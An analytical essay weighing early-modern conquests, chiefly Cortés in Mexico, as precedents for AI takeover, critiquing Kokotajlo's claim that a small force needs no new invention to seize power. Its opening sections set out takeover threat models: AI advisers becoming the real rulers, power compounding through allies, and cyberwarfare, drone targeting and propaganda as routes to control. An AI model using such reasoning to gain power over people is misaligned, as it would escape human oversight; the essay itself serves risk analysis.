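# Conquest without invention: the Spanish, Portuguese and East India Company conquests as analogies for AI takeover

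## The argument from conquest and the distinctions it needs

Between the early sixteenth century and the late eighteenth, small European forces several times gained control over states with far more people, soldiers and wealth. Hernán Cortés's Spanish expedition brought down the Aztec Empire, and Francisco Pizarro's brought down the Inca Empire. Afonso de Albuquerque, serving the Portuguese king, seized ports around the Indian Ocean to control its trade. Two and a half centuries later, the English East India Company, a trading corporation chartered in 1600, made itself the ruler of Bengal.

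Writers on AI risk use these conquests as precedents for an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over human affairs that people can no longer reverse. They ask whether a party must discover something new to overpower much larger rivals. If it must, an AI system would first have to make a scientific or technical breakthrough, and people could take the absence of one as a sign of safety. If the conquerors succeeded with weapons and methods that their own societies had long used, the absence of a breakthrough would be much weaker evidence of safety.

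Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) compares the conquests of Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque with AI takeover at length. He wrote it for AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop. He wrote as an amateur, taking his narratives from Wikipedia and asking historians for corrections, and he granted that such cases could suggest something about AI without proving it. A reader proposed the East India Company as a further example, and Kokotajlo then used it in answering a critic. The figures for the first three episodes below are his.

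| Episode | Dates | Size of the force | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés in Mexico | 1519–1521 | About 500 men at the landing; about 1,000 Spaniards at the final siege, with 80,000 to 200,000 Indigenous allies | The Mexica, the people of Tenochtitlan, who led the alliance of cities usually called the Aztec Empire |
| Pizarro in Peru | 1532–1572 | 168 soldiers on arrival | The Inca Empire |
| Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean | 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 European soldiers | Port cities and the states behind them |
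| The East India Company in Bengal | 1757–1765 | A few thousand at the battle of Plassey, most of them sepoys (Indian soldiers drilled and equipped in the European manner) | The nawab, or ruler, of Bengal |

### The strength-comparison model

Kokotajlo was arguing against the view that an entity can take over the world only if it has more power than the rest of the world combined. We can call this the strength-comparison model. It implies that the entity must start out as something like a major state, or else grow much faster than everyone else for a while. In a comment on his own essay, Kokotajlo summarized the view this way and said he had heard it defended by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who had also read his draft, and by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher.

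Christiano briefly dissented from Nick Bostrom in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion led by Katja Grace of a chapter from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He wrote that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at most stay within one country or coalition in wartime. He argued that a small group with a better technology will still do further research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless the technology is good enough to make up for the group's size. The group will usually sell its technology, because a technology earns more the more widely people use it. Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world.

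One reader thought the figure too high. He said a project would not need half the world's output if it could get hold of a well-chosen fraction, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or if it could steal faster than the world economy grew. Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold increase in productivity would leave the team with a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. (If output rises in step with productivity, those increases turn $1 billion into $10 trillion and $1 trillion respectively.) He doubted that theft would work, because he thought others were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to plunder everyone else. He allowed an exception for a jump in capability that was both fast and unexpected.

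Grace later gave her own version in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, attributing human power mainly to the discoveries people share and only in small part to any one person's intelligence. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, and having the mathematician John von Neumann among them did not drastically shorten it. She argued that if a hundred thousand people can together make a new weapon, we should not expect an entity somewhat cleverer than one person to make a better one.

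Neither writer quite maintained that a conqueror must be more powerful than all its rivals combined. Both compared how much a small party can invent or earn with how much a whole society does. Kokotajlo widened this into a claim about power in general, which matters because a party can acquire power without producing anything, by taking command of what others have produced. He also described a related but cruder view, which he called the China argument. On this view, China is far more capable than any single person and yet cannot take over the world, so an AI system would have to be far more capable than any person before it could. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, had already reported that people had several times told him it was unrealistic to imagine a single project whose AI improves itself rapidly and so leaves every competitor behind.

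### What Kokotajlo took from the three conquests

In his 2020 essay, Kokotajlo tries to refute the strength-comparison model by counterexample. Cortés landed with roughly a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan alone had, and he also had to fight an expedition that his own superiors had sent to arrest him. Pizarro took the Inca emperor hostage during a civil war and an epidemic. Kokotajlo uses the Portuguese case partly as a control on the other two. Neither plague nor civil war helped Albuquerque, and his enemies were technologically advanced, with more cannon and gunpowder than he had in several battles. His ships, armour and guns were better than theirs in some respects, but Kokotajlo judges that they were not dramatically better.

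Kokotajlo expected readers to accuse him of cherry-picking. He replied that three such conquerors from one small region, within a few decades of one another, could hardly be a coincidence. He also said he had never heard of Albuquerque until the morning he began to write. He knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there must be a similar story from about the same time, and went looking for it. Finding one is some evidence of a pattern, but a search for successful conquests would not turn up the attempts that failed.

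He then offered two explanations. The first was technology, but he thought it could not be the whole explanation. Even where steel armour, horses and gunpowder were completely new to the people facing them, armoured men still died and powder ran short. He asked readers to imagine that Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it expertly and gone home. Those warriors would have known the country much better than any Spaniard, but Kokotajlo doubted that they would have conquered Mexico. His second explanation was strategic and diplomatic cunning, which he guessed the warriors would have lacked. He traced it to experience. Pizarro could study what Cortés had done. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had been building forts and taking ports along the African coast for generations. The people they attacked had no comparable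 practice in meeting such strangers.

Kokotajlo drew four lessons from this. A small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly even though it starts with a minuscule fraction of the world's resources, has only somewhat better technology and cunning, knows very little about the place it is attacking, and has members who are fighting one another. Each lesson has a counterpart for AI. Kokotajlo compared conquest through diplomacy to a war between two groups of people, one of them with AI advisers, in which the advisers end up as the real rulers. He took Cortés's ignorance of Mexico to suggest that an AI system could start with little knowledge of the world and still be dangerous if it learned fast.

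The lesson about disunity is the least explained of the four. Kokotajlo asked why the Spaniards had been able to divide the local powers, when an ambitious local ruler might just as well have played one Spanish faction against another. He answered that the reason was partly cunning but "mostly other things", which he did not name.

In a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo instead described military takeover as a diplomatic process of getting people to obey. A claimant does this by defeating rivals in battle and by offering a better Schelling point than they do, meaning a choice people converge on because each expects the others to. The claimant does not have to beat every rival at once, because each victory brings allies for the next fight, and a rival may change sides after a defeat or without fighting.

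A simple calculation shows how a party can conquer rivals whose combined strength far exceeds its own. Suppose that it can defeat any single rival of up to twice its strength, and that it gains half the strength of each rival it defeats. Starting from a strength of 1, it can beat rivals of 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling its own strength each time. After ten victories its strength is 1,024, and the rivals it has beaten had a combined strength of 2,046. If they had all joined forces at the outset, it would have lost at once. The result assumes that the rivals never combine and that the defeated go on to serve the victor's purposes instead of their own. Historians of Mexico and India argue about both assumptions.

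In discussion of the talk, Kokotajlo admitted that if he had seen only an inventory of Spanish assets, he would have expected the conquistadors to defeat a force perhaps ten times their size. The empires they defeated were about ten thousand times larger. Someone suggested that no multiplier would fit, because once an advantage passes some threshold, conquest may spread like an epidemic, and its extent then depends more on how many people there are to conquer than on the size of the advantage. Kokotajlo agreed. Others doubted that conquest reinforces itself so easily, since newly conquered land takes money and soldiers to hold and no empire has ever covered the world.

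Kokotajlo first disputed that a takeover would need overwhelming strength. In a few sentences, he also concluded from the same cases that a takeover might be possible "without any new physical technologies at all", so nobody has to imagine swarms of self-replicating nanobots. His examples were software for piloting military drones and aiming anti-missile defences, skill in cyberwarfare, the analysis of military intelligence, and persuasive propaganda.

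Either of these two conclusions can be true without the other. A small group with sole possession of a devastating new weapon might defeat everyone else without ever being stronger by any ordinary measure. That would refute the strength-comparison model but leave invention essential. Conversely, a state with more soldiers than all its neighbours combined can overrun them with weapons they all know, which fits the model but requires no invention.

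### Predictions made before reading the historians

Readers' main objection was that disease had destroyed the American empires. Kokotajlo at first partly conceded the point, adding a caveat that his conclusion held "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He also decided to read more, starting with the nineteenth-century American historian W. H. Prescott's histories of the conquests of Mexico and Peru. Early in his reading, he published a list of what he expected to find and how confident he was of each item, so that he could not later interpret the facts to fit his existing beliefs.

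By his own assessment, most of the predictions came out as he had hoped. He had been 80 per cent confident that he would conclude that Cortés had a better than one-in-ten chance of winning without the epidemic. He did, because in Prescott's account Cortés controlled Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived, and the disease killed Cortés's allies in Tlaxcala as well as his enemies. He had been 90 per cent confident that Pizarro modelled his plan on Cortés's, and he found that the two had talked beforehand. He had given even odds that the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico, and Prescott's account supported this.

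Kokotajlo had expected the Mexica to be poorly informed about the Spaniards, but found that they had excellent intelligence from the moment Cortés appeared. He could not decide whether they had been worse diplomats than the Spaniards. Before his reading, he had ranked steel armour as the most useful technology. Afterwards he ranked horses first, and wondered whether the small warships the Spaniards built for the lake around Tenochtitlan should rank even higher.

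Kokotajlo eventually read three long histories, withdrew the caveat about chaos and disruption, and said his original claims had been correct. He deserves some credit for making predictions in advance, which few people who argue from historical analogy do, but the exercise is a weak test. Many of his predictions were loosely worded, as one reader pointed out at the time, and he graded them himself. Another reader objected to the choice of Prescott, who lacked many of the documents that later historians have used. And no book could have settled an estimate of Cortés's chances without smallpox, because it is a judgement about something that never happened.

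### Decisive advantage, invention, imported technique and organization

Bostrom says a successful AI project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", which he defined in 2014 as "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*). None of the conquerors had anything close to that. In the notes to her 2014 discussion, Grace asked when anyone had gained such an advantage on a scale smaller than the world. A broader term, "decisive advantage", is therefore useful for a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals in the contest at hand. Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage is the case in which the contest is for the whole world. Whether a lead is decisive depends on the situation. As EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out, a technology that would have let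 its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

Kokotajlo thought the idea for his essay had probably come from a comment in Grace's discussion, where a reader using the name JoshuaFox offered the Spanish conquests as an example of a decisive strategic advantage. JoshuaFox argued that a few hundred men had conquered a large empire, and that since it had happened twice it was no fluke. Another reader replied that the Spaniards had won by seizing their opponents' leaders and unintentionally spreading disease, and that their victory did not establish that they had held such an advantage. The second reader had a point, because if winning is the only proof of a decisive advantage, then every victor had one and the term explains nothing. For the term to explain a conquest, one has to be able to say beforehand what the lead consisted of.

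JoshuaFox had also presented the conquests as what happens when a small group has superior technology. Kokotajlo used the same events to argue that the technology need not be very superior. Both could cite Cortés because "superior" has two meanings here, which need separate names.

An *invention* is a device, process or piece of knowledge that nobody had before and that someone brings into use during or shortly before the conquest. An *imported technique* is a tool or method that the conquerors have long used but that is new to the people they attack. The steel sword, for example, was centuries old in Spain in 1519, but nobody in Mexico had seen one. The nearest local weapon was a wooden club edged with obsidian, which could cut as sharply as steel but did little against mail and shattered when it struck another blade. A Mexica warrior who met a Spanish swordsman had to work out during the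 battle how to fight against the sword. Although the sword was an imported technique, it gave its owner some of the advantages of an invention, including surprise and an opponent without a ready response.

*Organization* is how a side combines people, money and information, through command, drill, supply, credit and alliances. It overlaps with the "cunning" of Kokotajlo's essay, but cunning belongs to a person such as Cortés, whereas a system of drill or credit outlasts the people who run it. This difference matters for the East India Company. A form of organization can be an invention, an imported technique, or something both sides have known for centuries.

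Kokotajlo's remark about physical technology is narrower than it sounds, because his claim that new hardware isn't needed is compatible with a great deal of new software. A targeting program that nobody had written before, and that decided a war, would be an invention by the definition above even if it ran on ordinary computers and aimed ordinary guns. In his talk he added another category, better versions of familiar things, and gave the example of a rifle sight that fires at the moment when the bullet will hit. Someone has to engineer and build the first such device, but it needs no new science.

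### The argument in premises

Put in these terms, the argument that no invention is necessary runs as follows.

1. Small forces overthrew far larger states.
2. They did it with tools and methods already in use at home.
3. Their technical lead over their opponents was modest.
4. Organization, diplomacy and experience supplied the rest of their advantage.
5. AI systems could hold a comparable edge over people.

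Therefore an AI takeover needs no new science.

The first premise depends on who is counted among the conquerors. A participant in Grace's discussion objected that the Spaniards had numbered far more than a few hundred, because many discontented local peoples had joined them. Kokotajlo replied that an AI system would have such help too, and that its takeover might look from outside like a world war between human factions, one of which it was advising. On this reading the comparison still holds, but the precedent is a small force that ended up in command of a large one, rather than a small force that beat a large one. We then need to explain why the larger partner let this happen.

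Much of the disagreement about the third premise comes from the word "modest". For the Portuguese, it means that the two sides had similar equipment. It cannot mean that for Mexico and Peru, where Kokotajlo himself called steel, horses and gunpowder completely novel. There it means only that the equipment did not make the Spaniards invincible. When an audience member at his talk suggested that armour which local weapons could not pierce was in effect a godlike power, Kokotajlo answered that many Spaniards had exchanged their metal armour for local cloth armour, and that the expedition had several times come close to destruction. This shows that the Spaniards were vulnerable, but not that their lead was small, because a side can have an enormous advantage and still lose men.

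Kokotajlo reached the fourth premise by elimination, after judging technology insufficient, and called it a non-expert guess. He thought the guess hardly mattered, because if the conquistadors had no advantage in cunning, AI systems would not need one either, and his conclusion would be "even stronger". That follows only if no other factor made up for the insufficient technology. If smallpox, luck or the ambitions of local allies did, an AI system could have every skill Cortés had and still lack what won Mexico for him.

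The last premise is the only one about AI, and it is where the distinction between inventions and imported techniques matters most to the analogy. The conquistadors came from another continent with familiar weapons that were new to their opponents. AI systems learn from what people have already written, so any technique they import from that writing is already known to some people.

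## Mexico, 1519 to 1521: imported weapons and indigenous armies

Cortés left Cuba in 1519 against the wishes of its governor and reached the Gulf coast of Mexico in April. Douglas Daniel's *Tactical Factors in the Spanish Conquest of the Aztecs* uses the count given by Bernal Díaz, a soldier on the expedition, who listed 508 soldiers, 100 sailors and 16 horses. The Macmillan textbook chapter *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* gives 450 men, 16 horses and 10 cannon. Tenochtitlan, the island capital of the Mexica, had perhaps a quarter of a million people.

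Nearly every figure for the next two years comes from the winning side. The historian Camilla Townsend points out in *Burying the White Gods* (2003) that Cortés's letters to his king are the only surviving account that was certainly written at the time by an eyewitness, and Cortés was writing to excuse an illegal expedition. Díaz wrote decades later, and no Indigenous account survives from the 1520s or 1530s.

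### From the coast to Tenochtitlan

The Totonacs, a coastal people who paid tribute to the Mexica, became Cortés's first allies. Cortés founded Veracruz as a base, sent one ship to Spain with news of what he had found, scuttled the others so his men could not turn back, and marched inland in August. He then entered Tlaxcala, a confederacy of four provinces.

Tlaxcala was independent of the Aztec empire and, as the archaeologist David Carballo explains in Oxford University Press's *Native conquistadors* (2021), had resisted absorption into it for decades. It allied with Cortés in the autumn of 1519, before he had seen Tenochtitlan and after a war that he nearly lost. Kokotajlo made a mistake that affects his argument by describing Tlaxcala as a city considering rebellion against the Aztecs and placing the alliance after the Mexica drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan in 1520.

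The Tlaxcalans used a small party to lure the Spaniards into an ambush by a much larger force. In the battles that followed, the Tlaxcalans suffered heavily but wore the expedition down. Drawing on Díaz, Ross Hassig estimates in *Xicotencatl* that Cortés was left with about 250 Spaniards, some of them unfit to fight, ten wounded horses, a couple of hundred porters and fewer than a hundred Indigenous warriors. More than 45 Spaniards had died, food and ammunition were running low, and the men were close to mutiny. Hassig thinks Cortés was bound to lose if the war went on. The war stopped because the rulers of Tlaxcala decided to make peace. Their commander, Xicotencatl the Younger, ignored the order four times and gave in only when part of his army left him.

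Spaniards were already a small minority of Cortés's army before he met the Mexica ruler, Moctezuma. Cortés entered Tenochtitlan on 8 November 1519 with a few hundred Spaniards and, by Macmillan's figure, some 6,000 Indigenous warriors.

Moctezuma had followed the Spaniards' progress through relays of messengers and had apparently tried at least twice to have them killed on the road. Townsend argues that he let them in because he could not risk a battle outside his capital, not because he took Cortés for a returning god, a story that took shape decades after the conquest. The cities of the valley put up with Mexica arrogance in return for peace and closeness to power. If the Mexica army had failed to win quickly and without heavy losses in front of them, it would have shown that the Mexica could no longer provide these benefits. On this account, the Mexica also led a coalition, which their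 ruler feared losing.

Sources disagree about when Cortés arrested Moctezuma. Cortés told his king that he did it within a week and ruled the empire through him for months. Kokotajlo repeats this, and Daniel also puts the arrest very soon after the Spaniards arrived. Townsend, building on Francis Brooks's work, thinks the arrest came in April 1520, when a second Spanish army landed on the coast with orders to seize Cortés and he had little left to lose. She argues that Cortés was an honoured visitor until then. His men had one translator and depended on the city for every meal. During his supposed months of rule he sent nobody news of his success, although he had men who could build ships. One of his captains, Andrés de Tapia, recalled that nobody went more than a musket shot from their quarters without permission. The earliest Indigenous account also places the arrest late. Cortés had a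 legal motive for dating the arrest early. His king could annex only territories that submitted willingly or lost a just war, and if Moctezuma had submitted at once, the Mexica who later fought back counted as rebels.

The evidence for a late arrest is circumstantial but consistent. Restall's *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018) likewise treats the emperor's surrender as a Spanish fiction. This weakens Kokotajlo's judgement that Cortés had a reasonable chance of winning without smallpox. That judgement rested largely on the months when he supposedly ruled, but if Townsend is right, Cortés spent most of them as a guest in a capital he did not control.

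### Expulsion, return and siege

Cortés marched to the coast, won over the soldiers who had come to arrest him and hurried back. While he was away, Pedro de Alvarado, the commander of his garrison, had massacred people celebrating a religious festival, and the city had revolted. Moctezuma died during the fighting. In the summer of 1520 the Spaniards fled by night along the island's causeways. Townsend estimates that between 400 and 600 of them died, along with at least a thousand Tlaxcalans. The survivors beat off a Mexica army in open country at Otumba and took refuge in Tlaxcala, where the rulers again overruled Xicotencatl's objections to helping them. By then smallpox was spreading through central Mexico, killing people on both sides.

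Kokotajlo wrote that the Spaniards were cut off from resupply while the Mexica could draw on their home territory. The Spanish crown never put its full strength into the war, but ships kept arriving. Townsend counts seven in the middle of 1520 and three more early in 1521. They enlarged Cortés's army. When he prepared to leave Tlaxcala for the second campaign, he had 40 horsemen and nine companies of 60 foot soldiers, 580 men in all, according to a chronicler whom Daniel cites. At the muster of 28 April 1521 he counted 86 horsemen, 118 men with crossbows or harquebuses (early handguns) and about 700 other foot soldiers, about 900 men in all, along with 18 guns. He now had more than five times as many horses as he had landed with.

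Cortés had also prepared to fight on the lake, because a column of Spaniards on the narrow causeways could not spread out or use its horses properly. During his first stay in the city, he had his shipbuilder work on four brigantines, small sailing warships, in case he needed to escape by water. He had thirteen for the siege, and Tlaxcalan porters carried their timbers over the mountains to the lake.

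Before attacking the city, Cortés subdued the towns around the lake and gained the support of a breakaway faction in Texcoco, one of the largest. No one made a reliable count of the Indigenous army that joined him, and estimates run from Macmillan's 75,000 to 200,000, the top of Kokotajlo's range. The siege lasted about ninety days and nearly failed on 30 June 1521. Hassig says the Mexica captured 68 Spaniards on a causeway that day, while Townsend says forty were captured and sacrificed. Many of the allies then went home, but they came back, and the city fell on 13 August.

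### What the weapons did and where they failed

Townsend makes the strongest case for technology as the explanation. She argues that Europeans were bound to defeat the Mexica eventually, under Cortés or someone after him, because their equipment was so much better. She writes that the Spaniards were nearly invincible in the open. After regrouping in Tlaxcala, they fought for several weeks before Cortés recorded the first death among his own men. According to BookPage's summary of her later book, *Fifth Sun* (2019), the Mexica were smart and effective but could not overcome horses, steel and guns.

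Even Matthew Restall, a historian who distrusts explanations based on weapons, gives great weight to the sword. In a passage from his *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that Far Outliers (2012) reproduces, he notes that it was just long enough to reach an enemy who had nothing similar. He quotes the military historian John Guilmartin, who thought that the Spaniards' hand weapons shaped the kind of combat in which their other advantages took effect.

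Daniel explains that Mexica warriors stood about six feet apart because they needed room to swing their clubs, while Spanish swordsmen fought close together behind their shields. When a larger army surrounded them, the swordsmen could hold their ground or push into its ranks, keeping it occupied while the cavalry broke it up from the flanks and rear. At Otumba the horsemen repeatedly charged through the Mexica lines in groups of five and targeted the commanders.

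Horses could be decisive in Mexico even though they had become less important in European battles, where infantry with pikes had learned to stop a charge. In 1521 Machiavelli described an ideal army with no more than 300 horsemen to a regiment of 6,000. Nobody in Mexico had ever needed to stop a charge, and early in the expedition thirteen horsemen routed a large army at Cintla in Tabasco. Horses needed open ground to be effective, though. They were much less useful on causeways, and in mountain gorges the Spaniards twice lost more than forty men to ambushes. The Mexica also made extra-long spears, with which they occasionally killed a horse and brought down its rider.

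Spanish crossbow bolts and harquebus balls pierced cotton armour at a distance, and the Spaniards' metal armour stopped most of the arrows shot at them. But an archer could shoot six times for every shot from a Spanish gun, and the Spaniards needed to see their targets. The Tlaxcalans therefore attacked at night, but the cavalry broke up their formations and the Tlaxcalans could not regroup in the dark. On the lake, Mexica canoemen learned to zigzag so fast that gunners could not track them.

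Cortés thought the brigantines were the key to the war. With a good wind they could run down a fleet of canoes and sink many of them. They failed in shallow water, where the Mexica captured two. According to the online encyclopedia article *Battle of Colhuacatonco*, stakes in the lake bed also kept the brigantines from reaching Cortés when he needed them during the siege. They were still essential, or nearly so, because without command of the water the Spaniards would have had to fight their way in along the causeways with enemy canoes on both sides.

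The Mexica could do little with the weapons they captured. They used Spanish lances. They also made captured crossbowmen shoot for them, or perhaps teach their own men to shoot, but the bolts went astray. They captured a cannon but had neither the powder nor the skill to fire it, so they sank it in the lake to keep the Spaniards from recovering it. The Spaniards also failed with a catapult they built to bombard the city. Its stone went almost straight up and landed behind the marketplace. Nahua witnesses remembered the Spaniards standing around the catapult and jabbing their fingers in one another's faces.

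None of this equipment was an invention in the sense defined earlier. Europeans had used swords, horses, crossbows, sailing ships and guns for generations, and in Mexico all of them were imported techniques. The nearest thing to an invention was a form of organization. In the Italian wars at the turn of the century, the Spanish general Gonzalo Fernández de Córdoba had combined pikemen, swordsmen and gunners into small units that could fight independently and protect one another. The system was perhaps twenty years old in 1519, and Daniel thinks it served Cortés well. He infers this mainly from how Cortés kept regrouping his men into small companies. But the men were volunteers fighting for a share of the profits, and it is uncertain how thoroughly they had learned the Italian drill. If they had learned it, the conquest owed something to a recent innovation in organization.

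The Mexican campaign therefore supports Kokotajlo's claim that the conquerors used tools and methods already familiar at home. It gives less support to his claim that their lead was modest. Even Townsend, who does more than anyone to show how vulnerable the Spaniards were, thinks their lead was enormous.

Her idea of technology is also wider than Kokotajlo's, and includes ships, navigation and the printing press because they determined what each side could know. Moctezuma's messengers told him how many men, horses and boats the Spaniards had, and his painters recorded them. His scholars searched their libraries for an explanation of who the Spaniards were and found none. Educated Europeans had been able to read a printed collection of reports on the New World since 1511. The Spaniards could reach Moctezuma's palace, but nobody in Mexico could have planned an expedition to Spain.

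### A local war with foreign participants

Hassig concludes in *Mexico and the Spanish Conquest* that the conquest was less a victory for the Spaniards than a victory of Indians over other Indians, which the Spaniards exploited. According to the Publishers Weekly review of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall similarly sees the conquest as in many respects a civil war between natives.

Indigenous warriors made up about 98 or 99 per cent of the army that took Tenochtitlan. Tlaxcala supplied tens of thousands of them, along with food, knowledge of the country and how its people fought, and a refuge after the retreat of 1520. Its rulers could probably have destroyed the expedition in 1519 by continuing their war against it, or in 1520 by refusing to shelter the survivors. Any explanation of the conquest has to include their choice not to do so.

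Hassig looks for the reasons in Tlaxcala's internal politics. Its four provinces each had a king, but two of them held most of the power. Maxixcatl of Ocotelolco controlled the main market, and Xicotencatl's family controlled the army. A victory over the Spaniards would have made Xicotencatl the leading man in the confederacy, which gave Maxixcatl a reason to want peace. Cortés didn't create this rivalry, and he probably didn't understand it for some time.

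Townsend accepts that the Spaniards would have starved or been overwhelmed without allies, but argues that technology brought the allies in and kept them. Cortés wrote that he had burned more than ten Tlaxcalan villages, one with over 3,000 houses, while his long-range weapons kept the Tlaxcalans from doing the same to his camp. He said they sued for peace because they would rather be vassals than watch their families die. Within days of the retreat from Tenochtitlan, the Spaniards attacked unfriendly villages, most of which submitted. The Mexica tried to compete by offering a year's relief from tribute to towns that stayed loyal, while the Spaniards burned towns that received Mexica envoys.

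Townsend similarly links the allies' return in the summer of 1521 to the arrival of new military supplies. In Cortés's own account, messengers from Veracruz brought powder and crossbows from a newly landed ship, and the surrounding peoples then came over to him. The usual account is that Mexica priests had promised a great victory within eight days, and that the allies came back when it didn't happen.

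Much of her evidence comes from Cortés, which is an obvious weakness. She disbelieves his account of Moctezuma's arrest, and as a commander he had every reason to tell his king that people submitted out of fear of Spanish arms. The conquistador Francisco de Aguilar supports her on the importance of the ships, since he also recalled that ships arrived and that Indian towns then offered themselves peacefully. Hassig's evidence is also limited, because he has to reconstruct the thinking of Tlaxcala's kings from scattered sources, most of them written long afterwards.

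Indigenous sources do not settle the matter, because their authors had interests too. Carballo compares two of them. The *Historia de Tlaxcala*, compiled to persuade the Spanish king of the city's loyalty, shows local people greeting Cortés with turkeys. The Huamantla Map, made by Otomi painters whose people lived on Tlaxcala's northern frontier, shows horsemen cutting off heads at the same meeting.

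Much of the disagreement goes away if we separate two questions. The first is why some European force was likely to overcome the Mexica eventually, and Townsend's ships and steel answer it well. The second is why this particular expedition succeeded in 1521, when it could easily have perished in Tlaxcala two years before, and much of that answer has to come from Hassig's local politics. The argument about AI takeover depends mainly on the second question, since it uses Cortés as an example of what one small party can do. If victory was likely because more expeditions would have kept coming, the example shows what Spain could do rather than what a small party could.

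Restall treats allies as only part of the explanation. He attributes most of the outcome to disease, native disunity and Spanish steel, and thinks that expeditions like those of Cortés and Pizarro would probably have failed if any one of the three had been missing. SuperSummary's study guide to his book quotes his objection to the view that "weaponry explains everything", which he considers a modern form of the old belief in European superiority. When several factors are each necessary, it makes little sense to ask which mattered most. Tlaxcala had fought the Mexica for decades without taking Tenochtitlan, and the Spaniards could not even hold their quarters there on their own.

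### Five hundred local warriors

Kokotajlo thought that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment would have failed mainly because they lacked Spanish cunning. The history of the campaign suggests they would also have lacked several other things.

Warriors given Spanish equipment only once would have had no ships bringing more. They would have grown weaker each month as their powder ran out and their horses died, while Cortés grew stronger. By the final siege he was relying heavily on men, animals and guns that had arrived after the first landing. The threat of more Spaniards to come was also part of the reason to join him.

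Much also depends on who the 500 are. If they were Totonacs, the Tlaxcalans might have seen a well-armed neighbour as a new danger, with no reason to expect it to bring others from overseas. If they were Tlaxcalans, they would already have had a state and tens of thousands of soldiers behind them, and would not have needed to win over the most important ally. With steel, horses and brigantines, and Texcoco's dissidents beside them, they might well have taken Tenochtitlan.

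It is harder to say whether they would then have "taken over all of Mexico", because they might not have wanted to. Carballo explains that a dominant city in central Mexico taxed the others but did not try to run their politics, religion or economies, whereas Spain was building an empire of direct control. If the 500 warriors had beaten the Mexica, collected tribute and gone no further, the difference between their conquest and Cortés's would have come from their aims.

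Cunning is still part of the explanation. Cortés won over an army sent to arrest him, and he rebuilt his position after losing most of his men. But the thought experiment removes the Spaniards' ships, ambitions and position as outsiders along with their cunning, so we can't use it to judge how much the cunning contributed.

### Growth by alliance

In his 2020 talk, Kokotajlo described takeover as a process in which each victory brings allies for the next fight. The rate of growth is so important in this process because it compounds. If a force starts with *S* people and each victory multiplies it by *g*, it has *S* × *g*ⁿ people after *n* victories. A force of 500 that triples with each victory passes 100,000 after five victories (500 × 3⁵ = 121,500).

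A starting force ten times smaller, of fifty people, needs seven victories, only two more. If instead the force starts with 500 but grows by just a fifth each time, it needs thirty. Needing more victories also lowers the odds of success. A force with a four-in-five chance of winning each fight has about a one-in-three chance of winning five in a row, and roughly one chance in 800 of winning thirty. So a party's initial share of the world's strength matters less than how much it gains from each success. This is a problem for the strength-comparison model, which uses the starting ratio.

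The actual growth of Cortés's army was much less regular. The figures below combine those of Daniel, Hassig, Macmillan and Kokotajlo.

| Moment | Spaniards | Indigenous warriors with them |
|---|---|---|
| Landing, April 1519 | About 450 to 510 soldiers | None |
| End of the war with Tlaxcala, 1519 | About 250 in the field | Fewer than 100 |
| Entry into Tenochtitlan, November 1519 | A few hundred | About 6,000 |
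| Siege of Tenochtitlan, 1521 | About 900 to 1,000 | 75,000 to 200,000 |

Cortés's army grew roughly eighteenfold between the end of the war with Tlaxcala and the entry into Tenochtitlan, and Tlaxcala's decision to change sides accounts for much of that growth. Cortés had not defeated Tlaxcala, and on Hassig's reading he was losing. He kept the Tlaxcalan alliance after the flight from Tenochtitlan, his heaviest defeat of the campaign, but many allies went home after a smaller defeat during the siege. Winning plainly helped him gain allies, as the towns that submitted to him one after another show, but how many he gained or lost also depended on quarrels that had nothing to do with him.

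One reader of Kokotajlo's talk cited Restall on how local peoples sought allies against one another, and especially against the strongest power nearby. Another reader drew from this a more troubling lesson for the model. A newcomer would find support early in a war, while it was the enemy of the strongest power, but conquering one place need not help it conquer the next. By that reasoning, we would expect the peoples of central Mexico to have turned against the Spaniards after Tenochtitlan fell.

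On the whole they did not. Kokotajlo had already pointed out that Cortés sent Indigenous soldiers on new expeditions against neighbouring states as soon as he had beaten the Mexica. He answered the reader's inference by arguing more generally that ruling territory has usually given conquerors more than it took from them. Carballo notes that Tlaxcalans later fought for Spain from Central America to what is now the south-western United States, and Laura Matthew and Michel Oudijk called their collection of essays on such campaigns *Indian Conquistadors*. Readers of the talk also pointed out that the Spaniards at first ruled through local elites and existing systems of tribute. In places the Mexica had already conquered, the Spaniards were replacing one empire with another, so many people could serve the new power much as they had served the old one.

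### Allies with aims of their own

A more basic objection to counting allies as part of a conqueror's strength is that a coalition of 100,000 people lacks the single command of an army that size. The Tlaxcalans fought to bring down Tenochtitlan, and as long as Cortés wanted the same thing, nobody had to decide who was using whom. When the siege went badly, thousands of allies left, and Cortés could not stop them. Hassig notes that in the region's wars, support normally came and went with the fortunes of battle.

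The execution of Xicotencatl is weaker evidence of Spanish command than it appears. Cortés had him hanged for desertion, with the approval of Tlaxcala's rulers, on the charge that he had left his troops at Texcoco just before the siege and returned to Tlaxcala. Hassig doubts this official reason, because the Spaniards punished none of the other allies who left, and Xicotencatl, if he went at all, had taken nobody with him. He thinks the execution makes sense only in light of Tlaxcala's internal politics. Xicotencatl's rivals had good reason to welcome it, and the accusation came from another Tlaxcalan general.

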